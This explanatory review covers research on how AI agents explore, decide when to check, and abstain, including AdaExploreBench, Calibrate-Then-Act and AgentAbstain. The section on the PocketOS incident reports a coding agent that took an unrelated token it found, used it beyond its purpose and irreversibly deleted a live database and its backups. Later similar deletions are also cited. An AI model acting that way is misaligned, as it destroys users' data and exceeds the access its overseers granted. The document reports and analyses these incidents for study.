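| Disjunctive | Any one condition is enough, so the strongest one decides | e = max mⱼ |
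| Lexicographic | The measurements have an order of priority, and the first clear one decides | e = the first mⱼ larger than δ in size, or the last if none is |

Here xⱼ is a measurement rescaled to between −1 and 1, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant. The margin mⱼ is how far the measurement lies past its threshold, positive if it favours stronger action, and δ is how large a margin must be to be decisive. The program converts e into a score from −1 to 1, and each quarter of that range corresponds to one action.

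The main measure of success is calibrated accuracy, which gives partial credit for a decision that is nearly as good as the best one:

credit = (payoff of chosen action − worst payoff) / (best payoff − worst payoff)

calibrated accuracy = (average credit − average credit from random choice) / (1 − average credit from random choice)

In one case, the four actions, from mildest to strongest, give rewards of 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. The second action gets a credit of 1, the first 0.57, the third 0.02 and the fourth 0, so a random choice averages 0.40. Scores are scaled so that random choice averages 0 per cent and perfect choice gets 100 per cent. If this were the only case, an agent that picked the first action would score (0.57 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 28 per cent.

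### Results for eight models

Wang and colleagues asked each agent which measurements mattered and in which direction, once just before the change and again at the end. They compared the two answers with the real change to compute a recognition score, which is lower if the agent missed changes or reported changes that did not happen.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy, % | Tests per episode | Earlier tests repeated after the change | Recognition of what changed, % |
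|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 88.1 | 10.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99.0 | 7.0 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113.4 | 16.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42.2 | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 22.8 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 12.5 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 6.3 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran the most tests and came third. Gemini-3.8-Flash ran 25 fewer and scored 14 points higher. The four best models rank in the same order for accuracy as for recognising what changed, but the top three rank in reverse order for number of tests. Across all eight models, however, recognition and number of tests correlate almost equally with calibrated accuracy (0.93 and 0.92), because the weakest models do little of either.

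The six models that did clearly better than chance before the rule changed lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. An agent that runs no tests before that batch can't avoid much of this loss, because it has no evidence yet that the rule is different. Later scores are more informative, and in the last two batches all six models were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their level before the change.

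In 36.3 per cent of episodes, agents gave exactly the same account of the rule at the end as they had before the change. GPT-6 Luna did so in 65.6 per cent and Gemini-3.8-Flash in 12.1 per cent. Agents identified 33.5 per cent of the changes in which one measurement replaced another, but only 10.8 per cent of those in which a familiar measurement reversed direction. The scoring explains some of this gap, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it reports both the old and the new direction correctly.

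A simple way to detect a change is to repeat an old test and see whether the result differs. When a given model repeated more tests, it tended to recognise more of the change, with a correlation of 0.37. But the instructions may have discouraged this by telling agents to avoid redundant tests, "such as repeating the same case". A repeated test isn't redundant if the rule may have changed since, but an agent trying to comply could easily take the instruction to forbid it.

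### What happens with more evidence, or no change

Wang and colleagues ran seven of the models, all except Gemini-3.8-Flash, in three other settings. The first kept the rule fixed, which shows how much the change itself lowers performance. The second kept the rule change but stopped deleting past cases, so agents built up a record of cases, choices and payoffs without having to test anything. The third required a minimum number of tests before every batch, to check whether agents were simply testing too little.

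| Model | Default, % | Rule never changes, % | Past cases kept, % | Tests compulsory, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 28.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
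| Average | 32.7 | 38.0 | 43.0 | 31.2 |

Supplying evidence adds 9.4 points on average and removing the rule change adds 6.2, but these headline averages exclude Qwen3.5-9B. With all seven models included, the gains are 10.3 and 5.3 points, which widens the advantage of supplying evidence from 3.2 to 5.0 points.

Even with a fixed rule, the average score was only 38.0 per cent, so most of the models' difficulty is in learning the rule at all. The change hurt DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B most, because they can learn a rule but are slow to replace it. GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing from a fixed rule, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it was already near its ceiling. It also ran 99 tests when the rule changed but only 57 when it stayed fixed, so the change may have prompted extra tests that offset some of the harm.

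Compulsory testing increased the average number of tests from 43 to 63 per episode but did not improve the average score. GPT-6 Sol's score fell by 7.9 points, even though it recognised slightly more of what had changed. Qwen3.8-27B's recognition rose from 25.9 to 38.7 per cent, but its score rose by only one point. Agents therefore need to both recognise a change and use that knowledge to make better decisions.

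Qwen3.8-27B was also the only model that did worse when it kept past cases. It cut its tests from 42 to 17 per episode and almost never repeated one. Wang and colleagues think the old cases misled it after the rule changed because it relied on them without checking whether they still applied.

### Whether agents reason well and test badly

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents reason well from good evidence but are poor at collecting it. Supplying agents with cases helped but more tests did not, which suggests that the agents could learn from evidence when they had it and that the number of tests was not the problem. The remaining explanation is that the agents choose uninformative tests, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the tests directly.

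Unmasking the history also gave the agent more evidence. By the last batch, the agent had up to 88 past cases as well as the results of its own tests. Gemma-4-12B normally ran about 12 tests in an episode, so this increased its evidence several times over. The past cases also resembled the cases it still had to decide, which may not be true of test cases the agent made up.

GPT-6 Luna's results suggest that, for this model at least, the kind of evidence mattered more than the number of payoffs it saw. Compulsory testing gave it 45 extra tests, each showing the payoffs of four actions, and its score fell by 2.8 points. The 88 past cases raised its score by 16.4 points, although each showed the payoff of only one action.

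But the agents' descriptions of the rule give reason to doubt that they reasoned well from the supplied cases. Averaged over the seven models, the score for identifying the relevant measurements was 59.9 per cent by default and 60.4 per cent with past cases kept. Recognition of what changed fell slightly, from 22.6 to 20.7 per cent. The agents made better decisions without describing the rule any better. They may have been copying whatever had worked in similar cases, which is useful but requires less reasoning than inferring the rule.

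Wang and colleagues present an episode with GPT-6 Sol as a typical error, but it also fits their conclusion poorly. The agent had described the old production rule correctly. Just after the rule changed, it ran two tests that differed only in whether output was falling slightly or rising slightly. The payoff of overtime was −0.08 when output was falling and 0.12 when it was rising, while the payoff of resequencing, a milder action, was 0.67 and 0.51. Rising output now favoured stronger action. The test was well designed, but the agent failed to use the result. In a later case where output was falling steeply, it chose the strongest action and received −0.33, when resequencing would have given 0.50. At the end, it still reported the old direction for the effect of output.

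In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with older models, finding that combining knowledge over time is a bigger problem than choosing an informative test. When agents had to find which single feature of an object earned a reward, such as its colour or shape, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 chose tests about as efficiently as the best possible strategy. They had more trouble in Alchemy, a game in which potions transform stones according to hidden rules that the researchers changed without notice halfway through. Both models recovered from the change if they wrote regular summaries of their observations and received some background information about the game, but their performance collapsed without either aid.

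*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lends some support to the view that collecting evidence is the weak point. Its agents use software tools for tasks such as issuing refunds, and must establish certain facts before they act. In 96.5 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex program, judged correctly whether a proposed action should go ahead, but it completed only 52.7 per cent of the tasks in which it had to gather the evidence and then take one action. Agents often acted too early or stopped investigating too soon, but usually acted correctly once they had the facts. However, applying a known refund policy is much easier than inferring an unknown rule from payoffs, so these agents may have had less reasoning to do.

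A fairer comparison would keep the amount and format of the evidence the same and change only who chose it. One agent would use its own tests, a second would receive the same number of tests chosen by a stronger model, and a third would receive random ones. If a model did much better with the stronger model's tests than with its own, that would show its choice of tests was holding it back. It might not do better, because *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) cites earlier research showing that adults learn worse when someone else imposes the tests.

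### Free tests and announced possibilities

AdaExploreBench does not penalize testing, so it cannot show whether an agent can weigh a test's benefit against a penalty. An agent could run 192 tests in an episode, and even DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used only 59 per cent of them. Good's proof implies that evidence should not lower an agent's expected payoff if gathering it carries no penalty and the agent updates correctly. GPT-6 Sol did worse when testing was compulsory, so one of those conditions probably failed. The agent may have misread the results, or the extra text may have made the earlier evidence harder to use, a drawback that the scoring does not count.

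The instructions also help the agent notice the change. They list the four rule families, warn that the rule may change, and explain that a sudden drop in payoffs could mean that it has. The true rule is therefore always among the possibilities the agent knows about, even after a change. In the AGNI tasks, the agent was not warned that anything might be different. AdaExploreBench measures how well an agent relearns a rule when warned that it may change, and agents would probably do worse without the warning.

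Current models have little difficulty with unannounced rule changes when only a few rules are possible. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard psychological test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule changes without notice after a run of correct answers. Every model in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) was substantially less accurate than people. But Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* that the best newer models matched or exceeded a group of 11 people on a text version with three or four possible rules. AdaExploreBench, by contrast, has at least 1,792 combinations of family, measurements and directions, before counting weights and thresholds.

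The benchmark is also simpler than most real changes because payoffs are immediate and contain no noise, and every change consists of one replacement and one reversal. But three people who reviewed 40 of the episodes found them believable. On average, they rated the scenarios 4.95 out of 5, the replacements 4.56 and the reversals 4.09.

Agents also fail to check for changes caused by real events. *BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) tests agents with web search on requests for recommendations where a recent event has ruled out the obvious answer, such as the temporary closure of a museum on a travel itinerary. Agents scored up to 27.5 points lower when the request did not mention the event than when it asked about the event directly. In more than half of the failures, the agent had not directly searched for whether the relevant fact had changed.

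A scaffold can make such checks routine. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) records what an agent learns as rules that later results can overturn. When a rule fails repeatedly, the system retires it and runs new experiments, which use up some of the steps available for the task. The researchers tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5 in a grid world where the key that opens a door changes without notice after 20 episodes. In the easiest version, the success rate fell from 83.3 to 78.3 per cent after the switch, while the same agent without the use of learned rules stayed at about 50 per cent. In two harder versions, EvoBelief's success rate did not fall after the switch. When the researchers removed the experiments, the agent did no better than it had without learned rules.

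## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost: Calibrate-Then-Act

AdaExploreBench did not penalize agents for testing. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) penalizes every check and measures whether agents check when the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. The agent cannot see some fact it needs, such as the format of a data file. It has a prior over the possibilities, can run checks to learn more, and ends the task by committing to an answer.

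reward = (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) × (the discounts for all the checks)

A discount of 0.9 reduces the reward by a tenth, and a discount of 0.2 reduces it by four-fifths. A wrong answer earns nothing but carries no penalty, so the agent never has a reason to abstain.

### Three boxes

The simplest task is a version of Pandora's Box, a search problem that Martin Weitzman analysed in 1979. One of several boxes holds a prize. The agent can look inside a box, which multiplies the eventual reward by γ, or guess a box and finish. The best policy only ever considers the likeliest remaining box. If q is the probability that this box holds the prize and S is the set of remaining boxes, the value of the agent's position is

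V(S) = max{ q, γ[q + (1 − q) V(S without that box)] }

with V = 1 when one box is left. The first term is the value of guessing now. The second is the value of looking: the agent finds the prize with probability q, and otherwise has the same problem with one box fewer.

In one of the paper's examples, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ is 0.2. Guessing the second box is worth 0.68. If the agent looks there first and finds nothing, its best move is to guess the third box, which now has a probability of 0.28/0.32 = 0.875. Looking is therefore worth 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.192, so the agent should guess. If γ were 0.9, looking would be worth 0.87, so the agent should look.

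Ding and colleagues also give a simpler rule, which is to guess if q is greater than γ and look otherwise. This is not quite right, because it assumes that looking always leads to the prize. With γ at 0.7, an agent following the rule would look, even though guessing is worth slightly more (0.68 versus 0.672).

Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94 of 100 such problems when it was given the probabilities and could reason before acting. Without the probabilities it did so in 23, although no agent could reliably find the best policy without them. When it had the probabilities but could not reason, it did so in only 20, which is more telling because it had the information it needed. In the example above, it looked in the box with a 4 per cent chance, then in the most likely one, and then guessed the third, by which time the prize was worth 0.04.

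### Where the probability comes from

In real tasks, the probabilities are not given. Calibrate-Then-Act estimates them separately, adds them to the model's instructions along with the cost of each action, and lets the model choose what to do.

In the question-answering task, the agent gets questions about obscure facts and can answer from memory or first retrieve a relevant text. It should retrieve when

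γ × P(right after retrieving) ≥ P(right from memory)

Retrieval gives Qwen3-8B about a 58 per cent chance of being right. With γ at 0.5, the model should answer from memory only if its chance of being right that way is above 29 per cent. To estimate that chance, Ding and colleagues ask the model how confident it is and then correct the figure it gives. They fit a rising curve to questions with known answers, which converts each stated confidence into the share of questions the model got right at that level. This correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029.

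In the coding task, the agent must read a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses, or whether there is an extra row at the top. It can test any of these first, or run code based on its best guess and try again if the code fails. Each test or run carries a penalty. The filename gives clues. For example, "eu" makes a semicolon more likely as the separator. Ding and colleagues train a very small classifier on past files to estimate the probability of each option from the filename. It picks the right option 67 per cent of the time, which is about the best possible because they generated the formats partly at random.

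### Searching too much and too little

| Question-answering agent (Qwen3-8B) | Questions on which it retrieves, % | Correct, % | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieves | 0 | 22.6 | 0.226 |
| Always retrieves | 100 | 57.8 | 0.213 |
| Ordinary prompt, no reasoning | 97.7 | 61.9 | 0.244 |
| Ordinary prompt, with reasoning | 61.4 | 50.1 | 0.283 |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | 65.3 | 51.2 | 0.293 |

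Without reasoning, the ordinarily prompted model retrieved almost every time, however large the penalty for retrieving. It also had the highest accuracy, so a benchmark that ignored the penalty would have ranked it first. Reasoning raised the reward by 0.039, and the calibrated probability added another 0.010. The probability shifted retrieval to questions where the penalty was low, without reducing retrieval overall. Without the probability, the reasoning model tended to answer if it could think of a plausible answer and retrieve otherwise. That habit leads to too few checks when the plausible answer is wrong and too many when the penalty is high.

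A gain of 0.010 is small, and Ding and colleagues report significance tests only for the coding task. *CalVerT* (2026) provides some support from a similar method. It gives question-answering agents a calibrated confidence signal at every turn, which reduced redundant actions and encouraged retrieval when appropriate.

Unnecessary searching can also make answers worse. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. The average for the other eight fell by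 only about 2.5 points.

The evidence of wasted effort is stronger. Xie and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high. The model's computing cost per correct response nearly tripled, while its overall accuracy went from 60.4 to 60.0 per cent.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect and can make an agent skip checks that it needs. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each earning a dollar for success and losing a dollar for failure. They picked contracts so that each model could complete about half. All the models overestimated their chances, but their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke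 even. The models were deciding whether to attempt a task, not whether to check something, but the results support the idea behind Calibrate-Then-Act that models have more trouble estimating their chances than acting on those estimates.

Newer models are still overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had just finished a set of tasks predicted a 77 per cent success rate, when the true rate was 22 per cent. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on terminal tasks before they started. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated by 13 to 15 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

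### What reinforcement learning adds

An agent might learn when to check by practising, without anyone supplying probabilities. Ding and colleagues tested this in the coding task by training Qwen3-8B to maximise the discounted reward.

| Coding agent (Qwen3-8B) | Format tests per task | Code attempts per task | Correct, % | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8 | 0.229 |
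| Calibrate-Then-Act, untrained | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5 | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7 | 0.259 |
| Calibrate-Then-Act with reinforcement learning | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1 | 0.268 |

Training helped nearly three times as much as the probabilities did on their own. But the agent trained without the probabilities always ran a test before its first code attempt, even when running code carried a smaller penalty than testing. It had seen the same filenames and formats as the classifier, so it could have learned what they indicated, but it settled on this routine instead. The agent trained with the probabilities kept adjusting to the penalties.

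Adding probabilities to training gave a statistically significant advantage when a code attempt cost the same as a test or less. When code cost more, routinely testing first made sense anyway, and the two trained agents did about equally well. Ding and colleagues also tried a fixed strategy that used the classifier's probabilities but always ran code first. The trained Calibrate-Then-Act agent did significantly better than this strategy only when code cost the most. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the probabilities rather than from weighing them against the cost each time.

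In one of the paper's examples, the trained agent still chose its tests badly. For a file called must_eu.csv, the classifier gave a probability of 0.85 that the separator was a semicolon, 0.589 that the file used double quotation marks and 0.607 that there was no extra row. Each test multiplied the reward by 0.77 and each code attempt by 0.35. The agent tested the separator and the quotation mark, but it would have done better to test the quotation mark and the extra row, because it was already fairly sure of the separator. That plan has an expected reward of at least 0.177, compared with at most 0.161 after the tests it chose.

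### When the case is unlike earlier ones

The supplied probability summarises outcomes in familiar cases. To test how much the method depends on it, Ding and colleagues replaced the classifier's probabilities in the coding task with worse ones. The reward fell from 0.269 to 0.251 both when they swapped the probabilities of right and wrong options in 40 per cent of predictions and when they gave every option the same probability. It fell to 0.203 when they gave a wrong option a probability of 95 per cent.

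Calibrate-Then-Act concludes that approximate probabilities are good enough to bring meaningful gains, but its own baseline suggests otherwise. The agent trained without any probabilities earned 0.259, slightly more than the agent given poor ones. With confidently wrong probabilities, the agent earned less than even the untrained model with an ordinary prompt.

The misled agent still got 94.4 per cent of the answers right, because when its code failed, it could see that the format was wrong and try again. It made 2.26 code attempts per task instead of 1.46. Outside the experiment, many mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a directory, cannot be fixed by trying again.

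Even the worst of these conditions falls short of real novelty, because the true format was always one of the 12 combinations that the classifier and the tests covered. If a file separated its columns with vertical bars, the true format would be missing from the list, like the shared storage in the directory example. The separator test could only return comma, semicolon or tab. An agent could still discover the problem by running code and looking at the output.

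The question-answering method could fail less visibly on a new kind of question, if the model sounds as confident as usual but knows far less. The curve might convert its stated confidence to 0.35 when its real chance of being right is 0.05. With γ at 0.5, the agent would answer from memory and earn 0.05 on average, when it could have earned about 0.29 by retrieving, if retrieval worked as well as before. Ding and colleagues fitted and tested their curve on questions from the same collection, so their results do not show how often this would happen. A direct test would fit the curve on one subject, use it on another, and compare the agent's reward with that of an agent given no probability.

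Research suggests that calibration may be unreliable on unfamiliar tasks, though not in every case. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one correction worked well on familiar data but was less accurate than the model's uncorrected probabilities on a different set of maths problems. Another version of the method did much better. *CALIBER* (2026) reduced calibration errors on unfamiliar question sets but did not eliminate them. In *Blind Spots*, models predicted lower success rates on a harder set of tasks, but their predictions fell by less than their actual success rates.

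Costs can change as well as probabilities. *CostBench* (2026) has agents plan trips using tools with different costs. GPT-5 found the cheapest plan in less than 75 per cent of the hardest tasks, and models did significantly worse when costs changed or tools failed partway through.

Ding and colleagues also assume that a test never gives a wrong result. A fallible check can be worthless when a mistake would be very harmful, as with the directory's label. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives when this happens. Suppose an assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false and a check is right 90 per cent of the time. Under the paper's rule, a confirming result justifies acting only if a wrong action is less than 82 times as bad as abstaining.

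### Knowing when to stop asking

The question-answering agent could retrieve only once, but a doctor interviewing a patient can keep asking questions and has to decide after each answer whether to continue. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to make that decision. A second model asks the questions and a third plays the patient. At each point in the conversation, a fourth model attempts a diagnosis 50 times from what has been said so far, to show how often that information is sufficient.

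The training data consist of pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one, the last answer raised the success rate of the diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and the correct decision is to stop. In the other, Liu and colleagues replaced the last question with a less useful one that left the success rate below 30 per cent, and the correct decision is to continue. The two conversations are equally long, so the model cannot learn to stop based only on the number of questions. Each example includes a written explanation of the decision.

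Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model that shortcut. It became more likely to stop as conversations went on, regardless of what the patient had said. After training on the pairs, the model tended to stop when the decisive answer arrived, and its diagnoses were more accurate than those from always asking its average number of questions. This advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were not in the training data, but the untrained model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one both did worse there than asking a fixed number of questions. This is modest evidence of transfer, since the interviews had the same form and only the medical specialty was new.

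It is less clear that the written explanations help. The model trained on pairs alone was right 84.9 per cent of the time on a test of whether a conversation contained enough information, and adding explanations reduced this to 66.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues argue that explanations still give the model internal representations that generalise better, but their evidence is a test on about 30 conversations, and the results have wide, overlapping margins of error.

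Another limitation of CaRT is that its labels depend only on whether the diagnosis is likely to be right, so the model would stop at the same point whether the next step was a quick question or an expensive scan. Additional reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions to stop or continue but had no penalty for each question, made the conversations longer.

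## Holding back: the PocketOS deletion and the AgentAbstain benchmark

In the Calibrate-Then-Act coding tasks, an agent that guessed wrong could see its code fail and try again. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, acted on a guess and could not undo the result. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 24 April, and the company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

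### The deletion

Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the system used for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It needed a token, a string of characters that authorises requests, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the live customer database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

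The plan depended on at least three assumptions: that deleting storage would fix a credential problem, that the volume served only the staging environment, and that somebody could undo a mistake. Crane does not explain why the first seemed plausible. The second was false and, as far as anyone at PocketOS could tell that weekend, so was the third.

The agent could have tested the last two without changing anything. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes one request that lists a project's volumes and another that returns the details of a volume in a particular environment. Railway also has commands for listing volumes and browsing the files inside them. Some of these may have been added since April, but Railway's documentation already warned about deletion by then. Crane quotes the statement in Railway's *Backups* that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Eleven days before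 the incident, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, had tried to fix a conflict between two volumes by deleting one, but deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied by quoting the documentation's warning that the deletion request permanently destroys the data.

The agent could also have asked Crane. As with the directory that had no backup, the possible loss was so large that even a small doubt would have justified waiting for an answer.

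### Safe and unsafe experiments

Reading documentation or listing volumes is harmless whatever the agent finds. Deleting the volume to see whether the error goes away would also produce information, but it would do damage in exactly the case the agent needed to rule out.

Trying a change on a copy is usually safe, but it reveals only features that the copy shares with the original. The agent could have created a new volume, backed it up, deleted it and looked for the backup. This would have shown that backups disappear with their volume, but not whether the live system used the original volume, because nothing would have been using the new one.

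PocketOS had a staging environment so that mistakes made there would not matter. If the agent believed that its request would affect only staging, it believed that the deletion was a safe experiment. An agent therefore has to confirm that a test is safe before running it, using a check that would cause no harm even if the test were unsafe, such as looking up which environment a volume belongs to.

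Reversible changes are riskier than reading but safer than deleting. For example, Railway's command-line tool can detach a volume from a service and attach it again. Detaching the live volume would have interrupted PocketOS's service, but that is much better than losing the database. The provider can also make an action safer to try. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions like this one, so a wrong deletion now causes an outage that somebody can reverse. The delay protects a volume less if nobody uses it daily, as with an archive, because two days may pass before anyone notices it is missing.

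Even a harmless query can go beyond what an agent is allowed to do. Listing the volumes through Railway's interface requires a token, and the one the agent found was for managing domains. Asking Crane was the only check the agent was clearly allowed to make.

### Blame and recovery

Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. Railway's API deleted a volume without asking for confirmation and accepted a token made for an unrelated purpose, and Railway kept the backups in the volume they were supposed to protect. Crane wrote that every such token could in effect do anything. Railway's engineer Abdelwahab disputes part of this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious, and PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. However, the limits Abdelwahab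 describes apply to which projects a token can reach, not which operations it can perform, so Crane's complaint that a domain token should not be able to delete storage still seems fair.

Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its API gave them no such window. The risk to backups had already been raised publicly. In an earlier forum post, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny worried about accidentally wiping the live volume while clearing out test ones.

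Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026) that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token (*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Other people blamed PocketOS for giving an agent so much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

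Railway eventually restored all the data from off-site copies that it keeps in case of disasters. Before that, it could not tell Crane for more than a day whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS ran on a three-month-old backup while Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days. Cooper told Leib that it took 30 minutes from the time he and Crane made contact. Nothing in either account suggests that the agent knew about the off-site copies.

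### What the agent's explanation is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and listed steps it had skipped, including checking whether staging and production shared the volume and reading Railway's documentation. Crane calls the reply a confession and treats it as the agent's testimony about its own failure.

The agent's account is weak evidence of its reasons. The agent wrote it in answer to a question that implied fault, when it already knew the outcome and could quote its rules. A language model in that position would probably write something similar whatever had led to the deletion. Kraishan cites research which found that reasoning models often fail to mention what influenced them even while they are working on a task, and a later reconstruction is unlikely to be more reliable.

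Some of the statement can be checked against a log of the agent's commands, which would show whether it listed the volumes or opened the documentation. If it did neither, the deletion was a guess. But the log cannot confirm that the agent assumed the deletion would stay within staging. The agent may never have considered the live system, or it may have misread evidence about the volume. These possibilities call for different remedies. A rule to verify assumptions might help an agent that knows it is making one, but it does little for an agent that never thinks of the question.

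Any reasoning the agent wrote before sending the request would be better evidence. Researchers could also restart the agent many times from the moment it met the mismatch, with one detail changed, and see whether it deleted the volume less often. For example, they could put "production" in the volume's name.

The agent already had written rules, including one it quoted that forbade destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Crane confirms that this rule fits both Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording didn't cover a request to Railway, though its purpose did. Cursor also advertised guardrails that can block destructive actions, recommended human approval for privileged operations, and offered a mode that restricts the agent to reading until a person approves its plan. Crane concludes that instructions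 to a model are only advice, and that the systems that carry out its requests have to enforce the limits. Railway is using both enforcement and advice. It delays deletions, and it publishes written "skills" that tell agents how its platform works and what to check before they deploy anything.

Similar incidents followed. In July, a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, said that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database it mistook for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *I broke something* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These cases cannot show how often agents act rashly, because the news does not cover agents that check first and stop.

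### Abstaining from an answer

Researchers first measured restraint with questions that a model could only answer or decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning models to reason made them 24 per cent worse at it on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, where that training is concentrated. A carefully written instruction helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues do not think it fixes the underlying problem, which they describe as an inability to reason about uncertainty.

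This result contrasts with those from AGNI and the planted solution files, where more reasoning usually helped agents adapt and investigate. Reasoning may make a model more persistent, which is useful when a task has a solution and harmful when it has none. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests that models sometimes try to answer a problem even after detecting that it is unsolvable. The reasoning models it tested had some internal representation of whether a problem was solvable, but often did not decline to answer the unsolvable ones.

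AbstentionBench gives the model no tools, so an unsure model cannot look anything up, and the worst it can do is give a wrong answer. An agent can investigate before it acts, but it can also do irreversible damage.

### Pairs of tasks

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. In one half of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other half changes one thing in the instruction, the environment or the tools, so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent must pass both halves to pass the pair, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 per cent.

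The benchmark covers eight reasons for not acting. In 166 pairs, the agent can find the reason in the instruction or the list of tools before it starts. In the other 97, it can discover the reason only by using the tools.

| Reason not to act | When the agent can find it | Pairs passed, average of 17 models, % |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that the task needs does not exist | Before starting | 67 |
| A crucial tool fails | During the task | 56 |
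| A risk emerges | During the task | 55 |
| The instruction omits a necessary detail | Before starting | 51 |
| The instruction is ambiguous | Before starting | 39 |
| The stakes are too high to proceed | Before starting | 36 |
| The instruction contradicts itself | Before starting | 33 |
| Two sources of evidence conflict | During the task | 28 |

In one example of conflicting evidence, a user wants a briefing based on an approved 2024 policy document. The file's details give its version as 2024, but the official registry lists 2025. An agent that checks both should report the conflict instead of writing the briefing.

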